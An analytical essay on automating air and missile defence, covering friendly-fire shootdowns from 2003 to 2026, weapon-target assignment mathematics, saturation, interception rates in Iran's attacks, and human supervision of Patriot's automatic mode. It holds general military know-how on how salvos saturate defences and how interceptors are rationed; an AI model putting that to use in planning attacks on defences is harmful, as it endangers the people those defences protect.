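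Automatic firing would probably have repeated this error. A rule that engaged unidentified objects heading for the ships would have relied on the same data, with its missing replies and gaps in the tracks, and might have fired at the third jet as well. The fault also extended beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the deficiencies in Aegis. Unlike a mistake by one tired watch team, which endangers aircraft near its own ship, a software fault can cause the same wrong identification throughout a fleet.

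Other kinds of automation could have helped. The simplest would have been a prominent warning that IFF was unreliable, kept on the screen through the change of watch. The system could also have raised an alarm when the same object was marked friendly on one display and hostile on another. That alarm might not have come in time, because the lawyer noticed the friendly symbols in the same minute as the first launch.

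### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against countries around the Gulf. On the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time and that the cause was under investigation.

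Later official documents add little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a list updated in October, records the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives neither the weapon nor the cause. A September report by the Pentagon's inspector general assessed equipment losses from April to June, after the three jets were lost.

Press accounts go further. TWZ (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles and hit all three jets. That report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the first accounts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cites unnamed sources who suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) presented this as fact, though CENTCOM had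 declined to comment on it in March.

The physical evidence fits an attack with heat-seeking missiles. In one video, an F-15E flies straight and level until it explodes, which suggests that its crew had no warning. The Aviationist points out that the F-15E has no sensor to detect an approaching heat-seeking missile, whereas a radar-guided one would probably have set off its warning receiver. The small explosion and the survival of all six crew members also suggest a small warhead. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes another video that appears to show the F/A-18 and an F-15E close together, but nobody has confirmed that the video is authentic.

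Some commentators have drawn lessons from a different version of events. Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* describes air defence operators who mistook the jets for Iranian attackers on a cluttered radar picture, and New Lines Magazine treated the losses as a warning about AI. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, the losses are poor evidence for either argument, because a human pilot made the final mistake within sight of the targets.

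It is hard to see how the Kuwaiti pilot could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence duty first sends an IFF query and, if there is no friendly reply, goes to look at the aircraft. Even an F-15 with its transponder off would not be a legitimate target, he said, unless it showed hostile intent. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and that the pilot might then have "seen what he wanted to see", but he considered even this barely plausible.

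A pilot who had decided that a formation was Iranian could have attacked all three jets because of that one mistake, as the F-15 pilots did with two helicopters in 1994. TWZ finds it especially improbable that anyone would make the same mistake three times, but that would be a strong objection only if the pilot had identified each jet separately.

Whether automation would have saved the F-15Es depends on facts that neither government has published. A device that blocked the trigger after a friendly reply would have prevented the losses only if the F-15Es' transponders were working and the Kuwaiti jet had the right codes. The device would also have needed to identify which aircraft the pilot was aiming at. The former F/A-18 pilot said that a pilot can point and shoot a heat-seeking Sidewinder without using the radar. The automatic IFF query that The Aviationist describes starts when the radar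 detects a target, so such a shot could bypass it.

If a controller's mistaken instruction started the chain of events, a data link might have made matters worse. It would have put a hostile symbol on the pilot's own display, and the pilot could have taken it as independent confirmation of the instruction.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered its pilot in good condition. Two days later, CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", after Iran had launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation is under way.

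Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will now use "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side. The new term does not specify whether someone misidentified the F-16 or a weapon aimed at something else went astray. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. According to Abraham, an unnamed American official has since confirmed that American forces fired on it. Iran's armed forces said that another F-16 had shot it down by mistake, but an Iranian news agency gave a different account.

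If the preliminary assessment holds, American and allied forces have destroyed four of the five American fighters brought down in flight during this war. The only exception the Congressional Research Service lists is an F-15E lost over Iran in April, though it also lists an A-10 ground-attack aircraft lost to enemy fire. The high share of friendly-fire losses partly reflects how few fighters Iran has shot down, and it doesn't mean that friendly fire is common, since American fighters have flown a very large number of sorties. It also fits the arithmetic of 2003, because a fighter labeled hostile is probably friendly when nearly every fighter in the sky is friendly.

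How much automation would have helped here depends on what went wrong. If the attacking crew mistook the F-16 for a drone, a computer that checked the target against the positions broadcast by friendly aircraft might have prevented the shot, provided the link was working. If a missile launched at a real drone homed in on the F-16 instead, the crew identified its target correctly and the failure was in fire control. A computer could still have helped by blocking the launch while a friendly aircraft was near the missile's path, but this might also have let the drone through.

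## Choosing which target gets which interceptor, and when

When several hostile missiles approach at once, the defenders must decide how to divide their interceptors among them. An interceptor fired at one missile cannot be used against another, and a second interceptor fired at the same missile adds less protection than the first. Mathematicians call this choice the weapon-target assignment problem.

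### The assignment problem

The defenders choose the values of x_ij that minimise

Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

where Σ_j x_ij ≤ 1 for every interceptor i.

Here i numbers the interceptors and j numbers the targets. V_j is the damage target j will do if it gets through, and p_ij is the chance that interceptor i destroys it. x_ij is 1 if the defenders fire interceptor i at target j and 0 if they don't. Assuming the shots are independent, the product Π of the failure chances of all the interceptors fired at a target is the chance that the target survives. The sum Σ_j in the first line is the total expected damage from all the targets. The second line means that each interceptor can be used at most once.

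Suppose the defenders have three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit, and face two missiles. One would do 10 units of damage and the other 4. If the defenders fire everything at once, they have four sensible options:

| Fired at the target worth 10 | Fired at the target worth 4 | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
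| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

The best option is to assign two interceptors to the more dangerous target and one to the other. A person could find it simply by giving each interceptor in turn to the target where it would prevent the most damage. The first goes to the more dangerous target, where it prevents 7 units. The second would prevent only 2.1 there, so it goes to the other target, where it prevents 2.8. The third goes to the more dangerous target.

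The rule can fail badly when interceptors differ. Suppose two targets would each cause 10 units of damage if not intercepted. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of stopping the first and a 0.8 chance of stopping the second, while B can reach only the first and has a 0.8 chance of stopping it. The rule assigns A to the first target, where it prevents the most expected damage. B can then only be assigned to the same target, which leaves the second undefended against and the total expected damage at 10.2. Assigning A to the second target and B to the first reduces it to 4.

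Large cases are hard because every choice affects the others in this way. With 20 targets and 40 interceptors, each interceptor has 21 options (one of the targets, or staying on the launcher), so there are about 10^53 possible plans. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

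Most large cases are easier to solve than the worst ones. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that solving the formula directly for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes. Newer methods can handle more than 10,000 of each. They treat each possible group of weapons for a target as a single option, start with a few of these options, and add another only if it could improve the plan. An air defence crew seldom needs the optimal plan, because one that is 2 per cent worse but ready in a second is better than an optimal one that arrives after the targets have moved.

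The inputs are a bigger weakness than the calculation. Someone has to estimate each V_j and p_ij, often from a few seconds of radar data. The formula also assumes that every target on the list is hostile. If a crew has labelled a friendly jet hostile, as several did in the friendly-fire cases since 1988, a better assignment makes that jet more likely to be shot down.

### Firing, looking and firing again

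The defenders can do better than 2.1 with the same three interceptors if they have time to see what the first shots did. They fire one at each target, look, and then decide where to send the third:

| Result of the first two shots | Chance | Use of the third interceptor | Damage then expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets destroyed | 0.49 | None | 0 |
| Only the target worth 10 survives | 0.21 | At that target | 3 |
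| Only the target worth 4 survives | 0.21 | At that target | 1.2 |
| Both survive | 0.09 | At the target worth 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

Multiplying each chance by its damage and adding the results gives an expected damage of 1.51, 28 per cent less than with the best single salvo. Almost half the time, the defenders also keep an interceptor for the next raid. With time for three rounds, they could fire one interceptor at a time and reduce the expected damage to 1.13.

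According to The Spectator, Israel's layered defences often allow what planners call "shoot-look-shoot". Defenders first fire an Arrow interceptor to hit the target at high altitude. If they can confirm that it missed, they fire a David's Sling interceptor to hit the target lower down.

Working out the best sequence in advance is much harder than planning one salvo, because the plan must cover every combination of targets that might survive, and twenty targets have about a million combinations. Pytlak and colleagues therefore have the computer plan a few steps ahead, carry out only the first, and plan again once it has new information. The method relies on a correct damage assessment. When the radar gets this wrong, the defence either wastes a shot on wreckage or doesn't fire again at a missile that survived.

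### What a delay costs

Suppose a missile flies straight at a launcher at 300 metres a second, and the radar first detects it 40 kilometres away. The interceptor flies at 900 metres a second, and the crew must not hit the missile within 5 kilometres of the launcher. The interceptor is three times as fast as the missile, so they meet at three-quarters of the distance the missile was at when the interceptor left. The crew needs time before each shot to judge the situation and decide:

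| Shot | 10-second decision: missile at launch, then at the hit | 30-second decision: missile at launch, then at the hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 km, 27.8 km | 31.0 km, 23.3 km |
| 2 | 24.8 km, 18.6 km | 14.3 km, 10.7 km |
| 3 | 15.6 km, 11.7 km | Too late |
| 4 | 8.7 km, 6.5 km | |
| 5 | Too late | |

The faster crew gets four shots and the slower one gets two. If each shot has a 0.7 chance of a hit, 0.8 per cent of missiles get past the faster crew (0.3⁴) and 9 per cent get past the slower one (0.3²).

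The slower crew could make up for this by firing two interceptors each time, which would also let only 0.8 per cent of missiles through. But it would use an average of 2.18 interceptors per missile, compared with 1.42 for the faster crew. Shortening the delay further brings less benefit. A crew that needed no time to decide would get seven shots, but the extra shots could stop at most the 0.8 per cent of missiles that the faster crew lets through.

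Seconds matter much more against ballistic missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, cite a report that Israel's Arrow-2 can intercept targets moving at up to about 3 kilometres a second. If the missile in the example flew that fast, there would be time for one shot after a two-second decision but none after a 10-second decision. Real defences against such missiles have faster interceptors and detect their targets much farther away, but time spent deciding still reduces the time left to shoot.

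Delay also does more harm when many missiles arrive together, because the crew can run out of time to fire while there are still plenty of interceptors on the launchers. This is called saturation. In the original example, the crew has 111 seconds to launch before the missile is 6.7 kilometres away. If it makes one decision at a time and each takes 10 seconds, it can fire 11 shots. When 20 missiles arrive at once, nine face no interceptor, and about 12 get through on average. A crew that needs 30 seconds per decision can fire only three shots, and about 18 missiles get through.

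A computer that assigned all 20 targets at once would remove this limit. The defence would then depend on how many interceptors it had ready and how many its radar could guide at the same time.

### The rockets Iron Dome ignores

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, uses an automated calculation to reduce the number of rockets to intercept. Its radar tracks each rocket until the computer can predict where it will land. If that is open ground or the sea, the system recommends no interception. In the assignment formula, such a rocket has a V_j close to zero.

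Suppose 100 rockets arrive, 30 of them are heading for a town, and the battery has 60 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting its target. If the crew can identify the harmless rockets and ignore them, it can fire two interceptors at each dangerous one, and about three rockets hit the town. If it cannot tell them apart and fires one interceptor at each of 60 rockets chosen at random, about 17 hit the town. No crew could work out dozens of landing points by hand in the time available, so calculating them by computer is one of the clearest cases of automation improving a defence.

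People decide beforehand which areas the system should protect. During an attack, the computer displays where it predicts a rocket will land and proposes an interception, and an operator approves the launch. When a rocket may land within a minute, the operator can hardly check the prediction and mostly relies on the map of protected areas being right.

Ignoring harmless rockets also makes success rates easy to misread. If the battery in the example stops 27 of the 30 dangerous rockets, its success rate is 90 per cent, though it has shot down only 27 per cent of the 100 rockets fired.

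The dispute over Iron Dome's record is about whether it destroys the rockets it engages. After the fighting with Hamas in November 2012, the Israeli military put its success rate at about 85 per cent. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had also disputed Patriot's 1991 record, studied videos of the smoke trails and concluded that the true rate was below 10 per cent. Iron Dome's interceptor explodes near the rocket, and in many videos it seemed to approach from the side or behind. Postol argued that from those angles its fragments would rarely set off the rocket's warhead, which could still fall and explode.

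Israel's defenders replied that the videos covered only some of the interceptions and that towns had suffered little damage. Neither argument is conclusive, because the footage has much the same weakness as the television videos of Patriot, and sirens and shelters also reduced casualties. Israel has not published its radar data, which could settle the question.

### Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025

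On 13 April 2024, Iran launched more than 200 drones and between 110 and 130 ballistic missiles at Israel. An Israeli military spokesperson said the defences intercepted 99 per cent of them. Fetter and Wright calculate a lower rate by counting only the ballistic missiles that reached Israel. American officials told ABC News that about half of the ballistic missiles launched had failed on their own, which leaves 50 to 70. Nine or ten of these hit the ground, so the defences stopped 80 to 87 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the officials' remark. If only a quarter of 120 missiles had failed, the rate would be about 89 per cent.

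On 1 October 2024, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles and no drones at Israel. At least 32 missiles hit Nevatim, an airbase in the south. Fetter and Wright exclude Nevatim because the defenders may have chosen not to protect it fully. They look instead at the area around Tel Aviv, where the defenders would have tried to stop every missile. From a video filmed in Jordan, they estimate that 50 to 65 missiles threatened that area. At least nine or ten got through, so the defences stopped at most 80 to 86 per cent.

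Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, a blog post based on the same video, also estimates the interception rate at Nevatim. About half of the missiles that came down over Israel were aimed there, and the defences stopped about 65 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent around Tel Aviv. The post gives two possible reasons for the lower rate. So many missiles may have arrived together that they overwhelmed the defenders' battle management or used up the interceptors nearby. Or the defenders may have held their fire because an airbase has a lot of empty ground.

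Nevatim is an example of good assignment if the defenders held their fire, since the base stayed open and the interceptors remained available for cities, but it is an example of battle management failing under saturation if they were overwhelmed. The video shows missiles landing unopposed, which would happen in either case. According to the post, holding fire would itself be a sign of saturation, but a defender with plenty of interceptors might still save them for the next attack.

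CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict* reports that Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles during its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. The Israel Ministry of Defense reported in *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) that 86 per cent were stopped. This implies that about 77 missiles were not intercepted, but the ministry does not explain whether these include missiles that failed or that the defenders let fall on open ground. The figure therefore doesn't show that the defences had improved since 2024.

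### The 2026 Iran war

Interception rates were slightly higher in the 2026 war. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026), by the missile defence specialist Ralph Savelsberg, cites a report that the defences stopped almost 90 per cent of the 650 medium-range missiles fired at Israel. That is consistent with the number that got through, which was at least 16 missiles with a single large warhead and roughly 50 with cluster warheads, or about 10 per cent in total.

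The interception rate may have fallen during the war. Armstrong (2026) cites a reported 92 per cent for about 450 missiles in the first four weeks, and Lappin gives the same rate for more than 400. Missiles that got through may have been counted differently in that figure and the later total. If they were counted the same way, about 36 of the first 450 missiles got through, as did 30 of the last 200, and the success rate fell to 85 per cent. Savelsberg suggests that Israel may have been rationing its Arrow-3 interceptors by then.

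In the United Arab Emirates, the defences performed even better against missiles. The National (2026) reports that in the first week they destroyed 190 of the 205 ballistic missiles they detected, or 93 per cent. Another 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. Excluding those that fell into the sea, the success rate was 99 per cent. But 74 of 1,184 drones came down in the country. JINSA (2026), an American think tank, found that Iran's drones scored more than twice as many hits as its missiles and were much harder to detect.

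Cluster warheads make "intercepted" harder to define. Breaking Defense reports that many Iranian missiles released their small bombs at high altitude. If the outer defences had not stopped a missile by then, the inner defences faced dozens of targets instead of one, so a single missile could saturate them. JINSA adds that such missiles could scatter damage over a wide area even when the defenders hit them.

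Iran also attacked the defences' radars. It hit at least one American missile defence radar in Jordan, and satellite images suggest it hit others in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Savelsberg explains that losing radars slows the choice of targets. A medium-range missile separates into a booster and a warhead, and defenders want to fire only at the warhead, and only if it will land somewhere that matters. Sorting the objects takes longer when there are more of them, and longer still when a radar is missing. If defenders run out of time, they fire more interceptors than they need, and more warheads may get through.

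Iran stopped launching large salvos after the first two days of the war, so for most of it the defenders had a much easier assignment problem than on 1 October 2024. Some raids still did serious harm. Crissy (2026), in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, reports that in July a ballistic missile killed American troops in Jordan during a combined missile and drone attack. The mix of weapons may have overloaded the defenders, but interceptors sometimes miss even when they are assigned perfectly.

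By April, American forces had used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, at over $4 million each. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* puts the remaining American stock at under 1,000, with about 250 of the longer-range THAAD interceptors, and warns that commanders may have to take more risks. The usual assignment formula assigns no value to interceptors left over after a raid. A commander who expects more raids should therefore sometimes fire one interceptor where the formula calls for two.

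### How much of this to credit to automation

None of these results compares an automated defence with a manual one. The Israel Ministry of Defense praises the "exceptional performance" of its digital and AI systems in 2025, but gives no figure for their contribution. It also reports that engineers added improved versions of Arrow in the months before the war, the last of them a week before it began. Even if the defences did improve, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from better missiles.

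Nobody with a map and a telephone could track a warhead moving at several kilometres a second, predict where it will land and calculate where an interceptor could meet it. Without automatic tracking and calculation, the interception rate against ballistic missiles would be close to zero. This supports automating the calculations, but it doesn't show that the defence would have done worse with a person approving each shot.

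Other causes were unrelated to command systems. Fetter and Wright attribute much of Israel's success in 2024 to the country's small size and to the lack of decoys or other countermeasures on Iran's missiles. They attribute the low casualties partly to the missiles' poor accuracy and to civilians having time to reach shelter.

The interceptors' hit rate also limits how many missiles the defenders can stop. Fetter and Wright calculate that each interceptor had a 55 to 60 per cent chance of a hit if the defenders fired two at each missile. At 57 per cent, 18 per cent of missiles would survive two shots, however well a computer assigned the interceptors. A third shot would reduce this to 8 per cent. Better battle management could help by making time for that third shot, but only if the defenders had an interceptor to spare.

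### Connecting any sensor to any launcher

The US Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) is designed to give crews more time by getting them information earlier. A traditional Patriot battery fires using tracks from its own radar. If that radar is destroyed or faces the wrong way, the battery can't engage the target, even if a nearby radar can track it. IBCS combines measurements from many radars into one track accurate enough for fire control, and lets a crew at any command post fire any suitable launcher on the network.

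In the earlier example, suppose a second radar closer to the enemy detects the missile 80 kilometres from the launcher instead of 40. The slow crew, which takes 30 seconds to decide, can now try to intercept the missile at 53, 33, 18 and 7 kilometres, firing again each time a shot misses. It gets four shots, the same as the crew that decided in 10 seconds with only the first radar. Earlier detection can therefore make up for slower decisions, as long as the interceptor can reach the missile at those longer distances.

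IBCS had serious software faults in a user trial in 2016. It did much better in 2020, when soldiers in New Mexico used it under electronic attack to shoot down two cruise missile targets that arrived almost together. That trial showed the connections worked, but two targets are far too few to test the system against a saturation attack.

FPRI's *Lessons Learned from the American Defense of Israel* (2025) describes a similar aim of letting both aircraft and ground launchers use any sensor. But a false "hostile" label can also reach every launcher on the network.

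### Command software for Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would combine existing radars and interceptors with new ones, some of them in orbit. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the system's first large tests concentrated on command software and on new links between sensors and weapons. One of the tests took place in New Mexico in June. Officials called the tests promising but released no results. A group of nine companies is guiding how the command network is developed, and the Golden Dome office plans larger tests if Congress funds them.

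In September the Pentagon also asked companies for AI software to identify what sensors detect (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software must combine radar data, satellite images and intelligence reports, and distinguish objects flying close together. It must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. A long-range warhead moving at 7 kilometres a second travels 35 kilometres in five seconds. The software would attach a confidence score to each alert, and either a person or another machine could act on the alert.

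General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this does not specify who decides that the threat has sped up, or which shots the system may then take by itself. These questions are most urgent for interceptors in orbit, which can reach a missile only while its engine is burning and they are within range. If an enemy launched hundreds of missiles, nobody would have time to approve each shot, so people would have to write the rules beforehand.

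Gopalaswamy and Dant also searched the contracts awarded so far and found some for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon. They write from an industry viewpoint and want the government to pay contractors to develop those rules. They could be right even though the nine-company group exists, because that group could be building a network before anyone has specified who may fire at what.

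Israel's interception rates are a poor guide to how well the United States could intercept long-range nuclear missiles. Fetter and Wright point out that the United States is 470 times the size of Israel, that the missiles would carry countermeasures, and that even a few getting through would be catastrophic. Decoys would be an especially difficult problem for the assignment software. If each warhead came with nine decoys that sensors could not distinguish from it, the defenders would need ten times as many interceptors for the same protection, even with perfect assignment.

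## Who approves the shot: automatic fire and human supervision

Once a computer has identified a target and matched an interceptor to it, the operator may only have to approve the shot or stop it. Engineers call this supervisory control, meaning that a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets the goals and steps in when something goes wrong. People are often bad at this kind of supervision, even though it sounds easier than plotting tracks by hand.

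### From operating to supervising

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed giving each task to whichever did it better, the person or the machine. Hawley and colleagues describe how many designers later automated everything they could and left the rest to people. The remaining tasks may not form a coherent job. An operator who takes no part in classifying radar echoes as "hostile" finds it hard to form a mental model of how the system reached that label, and so can't easily tell when it is wrong.

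Automation leaves the operator with the hardest work. The researcher Jens Rasmussen divided control work into practised physical skills, following rules, and reasoning through problems that no rule covers. Computers can take over most of the first two. The operator still has to do the reasoning, but only on the rare occasions when something strange happens, and may then have a minute or less to do it.

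Operators who supervise automatic fire have little to do between engagements, and their attention fades. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the US Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Hawley, 2017). Some designers make operators keep a log to stay alert, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean. Operators' skills fade too. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s, cites evidence in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators removed from direct control are slower to notice a fault and to take over.

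*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a "Catch-22" in which designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The report says that "positive human control" requires the decision to fire to come from conscious reasoning, not from going along with the system's recommendation. By that standard, an operator who has to press a button to approve each shot may still lack control.

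A conclusion is harder to check when the display does not show the reasons for it. After USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress research programme developed a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat. In 2003, Patriot crews had to judge tracks mostly by a symbol on the display.

### How Patriot acquired an automatic mode

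In semi-automatic mode, Patriot recommends a shot and a person must authorise it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little, but Patriot operates much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

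Early studies, some of them Hawley's own, found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because the software was "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use that mode but kept it because some Cold War attacks might have required it. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* likewise says that both Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have fully automatic modes because a salvo of missiles can exceed what people can handle.

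After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to favor automatic firing because ballistic missiles left too little time for the semi-automatic mode. It was convinced that the automatic mode had worked, though GAO found little firm evidence of destroyed warheads. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished paper ten years earlier. By his account, the Army also reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews after 1991, just as their job was becoming harder.

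### Nine ballistic missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four partners deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes because other sensors had observed them well enough, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews chose not to engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

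This evidence is much better than anything from 1991, but nine engagements is a small sample. A defence with a true success rate of 72 per cent would stop nine out of nine about one time in twenty. The Iraqi missiles were also easier to hit because they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had. But their short range gave crews little time, and commanders wanted them intercepted at high altitude in case the warheads were chemical.

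### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the first shootdown. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, which seemed to be heading straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile killed both men in the aircraft.

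Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its lack of reply to the identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the jet met them as it descended to land. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

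The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. There is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that every coalition aircraft used. Loading the codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working, and a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode.

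The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could be fatal if the target was a real anti-radiation missile. The crew could also have consulted their headquarters, but only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

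According to the inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, estimates less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. They might have had time for a radio call through the other battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. This is more worrying than a finding of carelessness, because another crew following the same rules would probably have fired too. The British summary describes the crew as deciding to fire, which fits a statement by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic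 mode and a person confirmed the shot.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Eleven days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target, and each report made the others seem more certain.

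According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle from the command centre then said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

In the newspaper's slightly different account, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. However, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked copy of a 2004 news report, quotes the investigation's summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were then launched. This wording supports Hawley. According to the summary, the soldiers had also violated the procedures for obtaining launch status.

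The sources also disagree about what the radars had detected. According to the published findings, the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that there was no missile and that radar interference had created a false track. In his account, the interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile, found none, and homed on the nearby F/A-18. If he is right, the agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence of a missile, because the same interference could have affected both radars.

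The crews had seen false tracks before. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery during the war and watched operators wonder whether the missiles on their screens were real.

The officer could have left the launchers on standby while his staff checked the track. He could also, in principle, have aborted the interceptors in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because it was made with hindsight, and Central Command said nobody would be disciplined. White's father said the Navy had told him that his son saw the missiles launch and that they hit less than ten seconds later. In that time the officer would have had to realise that a launcher had fired, decide that three separate reports were wrong, and give the order to abort.

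Patriot crews could engage aircraft only in manual mode, but this rule protected neither jet because it applied only to tracks the system had classified as aircraft. The system had labeled the Tornado's track an anti-radiation missile and the track that led to White's death a ballistic missile. Any policy that requires human control for only some kinds of target depends on the system to tell those kinds apart.

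### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired at it. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. The board warned that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

The encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at least once.

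The second shortfall was that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot, AWACS and Aegis lacked the links and software to share their tracks routinely, although people assumed this sharing took place. The third was the Army's largely automatic procedure for operating Patriot, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

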